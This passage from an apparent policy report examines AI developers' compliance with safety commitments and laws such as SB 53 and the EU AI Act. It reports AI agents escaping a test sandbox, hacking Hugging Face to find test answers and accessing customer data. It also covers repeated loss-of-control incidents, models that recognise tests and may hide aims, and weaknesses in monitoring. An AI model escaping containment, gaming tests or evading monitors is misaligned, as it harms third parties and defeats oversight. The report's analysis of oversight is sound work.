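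The same problem affects comparisons between regimes. Athletes face unannounced tests at home partly because doping was already common, and the IAEA gained wider powers because Iraq had deceived it. Selection can also make enforcement look more effective than it is, because governments accept strict inspections more readily when they have little to hide.

The table also has too few regimes to separate the features. Even if each of the seven features were either present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways, and the table has only twelve rows. Several rows involve the same governments. The table omits violations that nobody discovered, which makes insiders and investigators look more successful than they are.

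Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when regulators target the worst offenders, but all four experiments described here concern factory pollution. In each, the regulator had legal power over the factories, and a single polluter could not threaten it with economic retaliation. Nobody can randomly assign sanctions or inspections to rival states, so the evidence on treaties and export controls will probably remain weaker.

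## Have AI developers kept their commitments and obeyed the AI laws in force?

AI developers made most of their safety promises voluntarily, and the first laws aimed at the most capable models have only just come into use. The record therefore contains hardly any proven breaches and mostly concerns promises that companies were free to weaken and accusations that no court has ruled on.

### Promises to the White House

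In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House about developing AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

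*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, equivalent to four.

The 16 companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, while the other eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

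These scores measure disclosure more than compliance. A company that guarded its weights well still scored zero if the researchers found no evidence of it, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Security teams also have good reason not to describe their defences. The 17% therefore probably underestimates how many companies kept the promise.

The scores can also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and excluded leaks and press reports, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice it did not follow. A company that already tested its models before signing also earned points for continuing, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. It does show that, almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had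 promised.

### Rewriting the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and limit severe risks from their models, and several have revised them more than once. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. For each change to what a commitment required, Zhu asked whether a reader of the company's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

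Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment changed, or which group of commitments, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that a commitment or group of commitments had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The last two rows count as undisclosed under Zhu's strict standard, which gives 64%, but only the last row does under the lenient standard. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

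Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research and development. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than strengthening them. By the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

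The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. Counting those as changes lowers the weakened share to 48%. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments but added 57. The study gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to stop training a dangerous model, so neither percentage can show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

The coding also relied heavily on Claude models, made by Anthropic, which did much of the classification and all of the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against 58% under Zhu's codes. The labels matched much more often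 on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the lenient 30% is probably the more reliable figure. But all the models used Zhu's codebook, so they would have repeated any bias in it.

None of these changes was a breach in itself, because a company may weaken a voluntary promise, and Zhu makes no claim about why the companies left changes out. Still, an auditor who compared a company's conduct with its latest framework could find perfect compliance with a rule that the company had just made easier. Downs and colleagues illustrate the same problem with school orchestras that play easier pieces.

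### The laws and their first results

The table lists the main laws that authorities or campaigners have invoked so far.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI | $1 million per violation | Two accusations against OpenAI, neither proved |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | A suit against OpenAI, not yet decided |
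| The EU's AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal investigations planned |
| US export controls | Prison, and fines of up to twice the value of a transaction | Anthropic obeyed an order to withdraw two models |
| New York City's law on hiring algorithms | $1,500 per violation | City officials found one breach, and state auditors found at least 17 possible ones |

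SB 53, in force since January 2026, made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers in California. Its strictest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, or have begun training one on that scale. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out what such a company must do:

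- It must publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- It must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.
- It must regularly send the same office a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

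A company can still weaken its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to list what it changed. Zhu found no sign that companies became more open after the law took effect. They did not disclose 60% of the changes in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after, though eight revisions are too few to establish a trend.

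Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier, stricter bill would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws.

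### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public accusation that a developer had violated California's SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

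OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards are needed only if a model also has long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex does not have it. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

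OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it published the clarification only when it released the model. It also told Nolan that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A breach is hard to prove when the company that wrote the rule also interprets it and runs the test. A court could still find OpenAI's reading unreasonable, but none has yet considered the question.

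In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, about OpenAI's Astra models. It said the company had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle than the first, because an outsider can check whether a document is public without knowing how the model behaves.

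### The hack that no one had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. AI agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

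According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The hack did not cause harm on that scale.

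One category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The escape looks closest to this category, but a model can get out of a badly sealed test environment without deceiving anyone.

The gap was partly deliberate: late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly. Near misses are often the most useful incidents for a regulator to learn about, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said that choosing this narrower law over his original bill was a mistake.

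OpenAI announced the hack on 21 July, although SB 53 did not require it to. That counts in its favour, but the company could hardly have kept the hack secret, since the victim already knew. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had opposed Wiener's original bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it.

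### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53. The two laws it does cite are much older than frontier AI, and neither depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

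The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

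The gap between 80 and 27 shows how little outsiders could have learned from the public list. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state obtained the larger number only through an investigation, and it accuses OpenAI of obstructing its work by answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The gap does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because some of the incidents may have been trivial and SB 53 would not have required the company to report most of them.

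OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that since the hack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, which gives his first point some support. But showing that rivals have the same problem does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

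OpenAI has acknowledged both the escape and the attack. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI's statements were misleading and whether its testing amounts to a public nuisance.

The penalties could be small. They would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, but could be far higher if it counted every misled customer. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Either could cost the company more than the penalties.

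### Europe's new powers

The European Commission can impose much larger fines than California can. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for a single violation of SB 53.

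The Commission has not yet used these powers against a leading developer. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act has a gap like the one in California's law, because it does not cover some of the most dangerous work a developer does before release. A high maximum fine also does little to deter violations if regulators seldom impose one, as with European data protection law.

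The EU is better placed than the public to notice when a company weakens its framework. According to Zhu, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the Commission's AI Office each new version of their framework within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why it changed. The office can therefore compare the versions even if the changelog is vague.

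### An order that Anthropic obeyed

In June 2026, the US government got AI developers to comply far more quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days in which its competitors kept selling their best models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

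The same department has struggled to keep Nvidia's chips out of China under the same body of law. Smuggled chips end up in buildings that other people control, whereas Anthropic runs its models on servers where it can cut off access. The order named only Anthropic, and any customer could have checked within minutes whether the models were still available. Anthropic therefore had almost no chance of disobeying in secret and a great deal to lose if it tried.

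The episode is good evidence that a frontier developer will obey a direct order when its compliance is public, even when obeying hurts the company. It is much weaker evidence about duties carried out in private, such as testing a model honestly or monitoring its agents. It also doesn't show that the order was wise. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

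### A hiring law whose breaches were hard to see

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required a yearly independent bias audit of employers that rely heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants in the city. But each employer decides for itself whether it relies on the software enough for the law to apply, so outsiders cannot tell which employers the law covers.

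Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The students could not tell whether an employer that posted nothing was breaking the law or had no duty under it. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could therefore have been anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used software that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

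The city's own enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software influenced the decision, so few complaints are to be expected. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

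The case it found concerned an employer's paperwork rather than a frontier model, and is the closest thing to a proven breach of any of the AI-specific laws described here.

### What an outside evaluator could see

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July. METR had seen more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

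Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one case, but it is what one would expect if a company chooses which evidence about itself to publish. The case does not show that Anthropic broke a commitment, because a company can do what it promised and still have poor evidence that its models are safe.

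In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that outside review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could have been preparing to make it anyway.

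METR's access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and resembles the worry about military secrets that makes states refuse weapons inspectors. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

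### The dismissed researchers

A dispute at OpenAI also involves contact with METR. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

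The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reason to punish employees for handling secrets carelessly, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders. The three researchers say they fear that open disagreement about safety has already suffered. This matters because enforcers in other fields have often depended on insiders.

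SB 53 offers only limited protection to employees who report concerns about AI developers. It bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

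## What does this record imply for rules on frontier AI?

A satellite photograph can show that a company is building a large data centre, but not whether the company tested a model honestly. The table sorts possible rules on frontier AI by how easily an outsider could notice a breach, starting with the easiest. The comparisons and predictions are judgements, and no past regime matches AI exactly.

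| Rule | Who could notice a breach | Closest past regime | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on large computing sites | Other governments, power companies | Naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s | Good compliance at the largest sites |
| Limits on where chips may go | Whoever visits the warehouse | Current AI chip controls | Smuggling through resellers |
| Duties to publish documents | Anyone | European cookie banners | Many documents, often with little in them |
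| Duties to report incidents | The company, and sometimes a victim | National reports of CFC-11 production | Missing reports wherever nobody else has evidence |
| Standards for safety testing | An expert who repeats the tests | European car tests before 2017 | Results that exaggerate real safety |
| Rules on conduct before release | Employees | The Biological Weapons Convention | Breaches that last until an insider talks |

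A large computing site is hard to hide, as a battleship was, but its purpose is less obvious. A company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. Outside observation can therefore help enforce a limit on how much computing power a company has, but not on what the company does with it.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a required document, which is how the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments. But a published document may still be useless. Reject buttons also spread across European websites, and most of those that researchers clicked did not stop the tracking. Lawmakers who want useful documents will have to specify what goes in them.

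Outsiders discovered the illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifted to monitoring stations. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems also leaves evidence with its victim. But an agent that escapes from a test and does no damage may leave evidence only with its developer, which can decide that the incident falls below the reporting threshold.

Safety tests for AI have a weakness that car tests lacked. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because the model only has to display it once. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a test cannot prove that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals an aim during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised a test, whereas some AI models can tell tests from real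 use although nobody designed them to. Even an honest developer could therefore give a regulator a misleading result.

Examining a model's internal activity may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about ten in eleven alarms would be false. Outside evaluators also rarely get enough access to run such detectors.

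The Soviet germ weapons programme is probably too pessimistic a comparison for conduct inside companies. A Soviet scientist who talked risked prison, while an AI researcher can resign and call a newspaper. Courts can also make a company hand over documents. Serious breaches should therefore become public sooner, though perhaps not before the company has released the model.

### Would the fines be large enough?

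Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue can earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before it finishes the required safety tests. By Becker's formula, the early release loses money on average only if the chance of punishment is higher than the gain divided by the fine. The maximum fine for this company would be $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 and $300 million (3% of revenue) under the EU's AI Act. The table shows the detection rate needed to deter the company if every detected breach brings the maximum fine.

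| Gain from early release | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| $50 million | No rate is high enough | 17% |
| $200 million | No rate is high enough | 67% |
| $400 million | No rate is high enough | No rate is high enough |

One SB 53 fine is less than an hour of this company's revenue, so it can't deter any release worth more than the fine. The EU fine is serious, at about 11 days' revenue, but being first with a much better model could be worth more.

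It is optimistic to assume that every discovered breach brings the maximum fine. If the European Commission fined only half of the breaches it discovered, the detection rate needed to deter the $50 million release would double to 33%. If its usual fine were a tenth of the maximum, or $30 million, even certain detection would not deter the release. Few cases under European data protection law end in a fine, which suggests that both scenarios are plausible.

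A court can also make a company give up what it gained, as California is asking in its suit against OpenAI under older laws. Combined with a small fine, this makes a breach unprofitable on average only when punishment is almost certain. If the company had to hand over the $50 million and pay a $1 million fine, the chance of punishment would have to be above 98% for the breach to lose money.

The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the EU's power to restrict a model's sale, all of which strengthen deterrence. It also leaves out what the company would lose if a rival released first, which could make the gain from breaking the rule much larger than $50 million. And it compares the fine only with the company's gain, without counting the harm to everyone else. If a model caused a disaster, the damage could exceed everything its developer owned, and no fine could make up for it.

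### Who would choose and pay the checkers?

This question is central because auditors in the Gujarat experiment became far more honest under rules that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. The table applies the question to current laws and proposals.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Voluntary promise | The company | The company |
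| Illinois's yearly audit | Law | The company | The company |
| Third-party compliance reviews | Proposal | The company, if voluntary | The company, if voluntary |
| Embedded assessments | Two pilots, and promises by chief executives | The company and evaluator agree | Left to each agreement |
| State evaluators under California's AB 1 | Bill | The state | Left open in the author's summary |
| A list of every change to a safety framework | Proposal | Any reader can check | Nobody needs to |
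| Whistleblower protection | Law in California, which AB 1 would strengthen | Nobody | Nobody |

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

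In December, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start before the standards exist, and the companies will write the standards themselves.

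The companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules, except that Gujarat's audits were compulsory. Journalists will watch six famous companies more closely than anyone watched those factories, which may keep the auditors more honest. Even so, the accord's auditors will probably report more favorably on the companies than a neutral checker would.

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider examines whether a company has followed its own safety framework. This is narrower and easier than judging whether a model is safe, because the reviewer can compare records with a written promise. But a company that pays its reviewer can pick a lenient one, and a company can also weaken its framework and then pass the review honestly.

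California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a state registry of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

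A registry could support a system like Gujarat's reformed one. The state could pick each company's auditor at random, pay the auditor from a levy on all developers, and have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests. The main obstacle is that few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer. A random draw from three or four auditors gives much less protection than a draw from dozens, because each auditor can expect to audit the same company again.

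### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. This exposed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They call this an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

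A second visit showed the limits of working by invitation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly use the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much to read that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

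Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Continuous checking has a clear advantage over scheduled visits, because American cities had cleaner air on days when they knew the monitors were running. The developer could remove sensitive details from the report but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluator would tell readers when a removal affected the conclusions. This would improve on METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research.

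The plan is weaker on what happens after evaluators find a problem. They would take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to go to the government too, but only as the practice matures and if other measures have failed. In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution mainly at factories that the state was likely to punish, so a report that stays within the company may achieve little.

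Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents. In the United States, government inspectors in those industries have the legal power to enter, so a company can't end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Evaluators who share an office with the people they check may come to adopt their views during a long posting, so a time limit like Gujarat's three years per factory would be sensible.

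AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would give evaluators such a legal footing. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. State officials could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

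AB 1 also covers the kind of escape that California said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. A short deadline doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident, as OpenAI allegedly did with the Hugging Face attack, so the evaluators' access to monitoring systems may matter more.

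AB 1 is the proposal for checkers that comes closest to the Gujarat reform, because the company would not choose who checks it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses it in *RTFB* and sums it up as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The evidence supports his enthusiasm for the evaluators, but lawmakers still have to secure money for them that no developer can cut off, and somebody should repeat a sample of their work.

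Even without evaluators on site, a regulator could ask for better information. SB 53 does not specify what companies must put in their quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests specific questions, such as how long models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An insider or investigator can later contradict specific answers more easily than a vague statement that oversight is "appropriate".

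### Rules that need no inspector

Requiring companies to list every change to their safety frameworks would take little effort, and any reader could check the list against the old and new versions. Readers would learn a good deal, since companies now leave many material changes out of their announcements. Companies could still weaken their frameworks, but they would have to do so openly. The EU's code of practice already requires such a changelog for regulators, and publishing it would let everyone else check it too.

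Insiders are the most likely source of evidence about what a company does before it releases a model. SB 53 does not protect staff who report concerns to an outside evaluator. That gap will matter more if evaluators start working inside companies, because employees will talk to them every day. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protection, and it should cover reports to evaluators the state assigns. Protection alone probably won't deter many breaches, but it makes them harder to keep secret as more people learn of them.

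### Agreements between states

No regulator has authority over governments that agree to limit AI, so each must check for itself that the others are complying. Seth and Sankarapu cite proposals to verify such agreements through hardware security, site inspections, records of computing use, information from personnel and information-sharing. These methods reveal much more about how much computing power a country is using, and where, than about the models it produces.

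An inspector might have to see the code, the data or the model to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, and a rival could copy any of these. Companies can reduce this danger by supervising evaluators, restricting what leaves the building and making evaluators wait before joining a competitor. They can also sue an evaluator who breaks these terms, but a government has no court that could undo a rival's theft of a training method.

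The missile sensor that American officials devised for the INF Treaty solved a similar problem. A sealed meter that counted a data centre's operations, without reading the model, might help verify a limit on the size of training runs. Both sides would have to trust the meter and be confident that every large site had one.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, they draw about 42 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Better algorithms weaken such a limit, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing.

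If algorithms became three times as efficient every year (an invented rate), two years later about 3,600 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, using less than 5 megawatts. A government could hide that many chips in an ordinary data centre, and smugglers have probably taken far more into China.

Faster progress also makes an agreement harder to reach, because in Coe and Vaynman's model an agreement needs a higher detection rate when a secret project can move faster. Negotiators could respond by lowering the computing limit each year, but a lower limit covers more sites and would expose more ordinary civilian and military work to inspectors.

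Progress also erodes the size thresholds in domestic laws. AB 1 would lower the size threshold for frontier AI from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz. That tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate, or about 15 months at a sixfold rate.

### Is AI easier or harder to police?

One reason for optimism about compliance is that frontier AI has few developers. About a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, while millions of organisations fall under European data protection law. A regulator could visit all of those developers and learn each one's habits. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated. Developers run many of their best models on servers they control, so they can obey an order quickly, as Anthropic did in June.

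Some developers say they want stricter rules, as OpenAI did in August, and some employees of leading developers support AB 1. Companies do not always act in line with their lobbying, but a regulator's job is easier when the people it regulates share some of its fears.

However, European carmakers complied poorly even though there were few of them, and Nvidia's central position has not stopped smuggling. The gains from breaking an AI rule could also be far larger than a foam maker's savings from using a cheap chemical. If developers believe that the first company to automate AI research will leave the others behind, a fine of 11 days' revenue may do little to deter them.

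Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack the control that made Anthropic's compliance easy to check. A regulator can order a developer to stop distributing such a model, but copies will remain on other people's computers. Rules for these models therefore have to work before release, when breaches are hardest to detect.

Regulators also know less than the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify it. This is reasonable while the technology changes every few months, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. But Japanese officials also trusted Toshiba Machine to describe its own milling machines. The bargain requires officials or evaluators who can test what a company tells them,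 and California is still building that capacity.

AI looks easier to police than most of the technologies in this record when a rule concerns something outsiders can observe, such as a large site or a product on sale, but harder when it concerns a model's hidden properties or a developer's private conduct. Many of the gravest risks fall into the second group.

### Would strict rules help less careful rivals?

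Strict rules could move work to less careful developers, either by raising costs for companies that obey or by giving a lead to those outside the law's reach. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A developer that skipped that security work could move faster. This competitive incentive is real, and the foam makers who obeyed the CFC-11 ban faced it too.

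Another objection is that strict rules protect the leading developers. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in California's new bills apply only to frontier developers, and so disadvantage the leaders. The $100 million threshold for AB 1's strongest duties supports him, but a fast-growing company would have to prepare for those duties before it could easily afford to.

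The argument about careless rivals is stronger against SB 27, a second California bill introduced on the same day. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that it would limit the computing power developers may devote to AI research. Mowshowitz adds that it could also delay the use of new models for research and limit how fast AI abilities advance. He accepts that this would slow American developers, and supports it because he thinks AI may soon improve itself without human help.

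A limit on research computing would also be hard to check. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments, so a company could relabel research as product work, and outsiders could tell the difference only from its internal records. Such a limit could therefore work well only after evaluators of the kind AB 1 proposes were in place.

Governments can answer part of the objection by applying a rule to everyone who sells in their market, wherever the seller is based, as European data protection law does. A careless foreign developer must then comply or lose those customers. This works less well against a developer that gives its model away or works for a foreign military.

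Whether a strict rule reduces danger depends on how much of the restricted work moves to rivals and how much more dangerous it becomes there. Suppose half of the work moves to rivals and the rest stops. If the rivals' work is one and a half times as dangerous, total danger falls by 25%. If it is twice as dangerous, total danger stays the same, and if it is more dangerous than that, total danger rises. Nobody has measured either number for AI. Rerouting and substitution replaced about half of the banned goods that Russia lost, so it would be a mistake to assume that all restricted AI work would move, or that none would.
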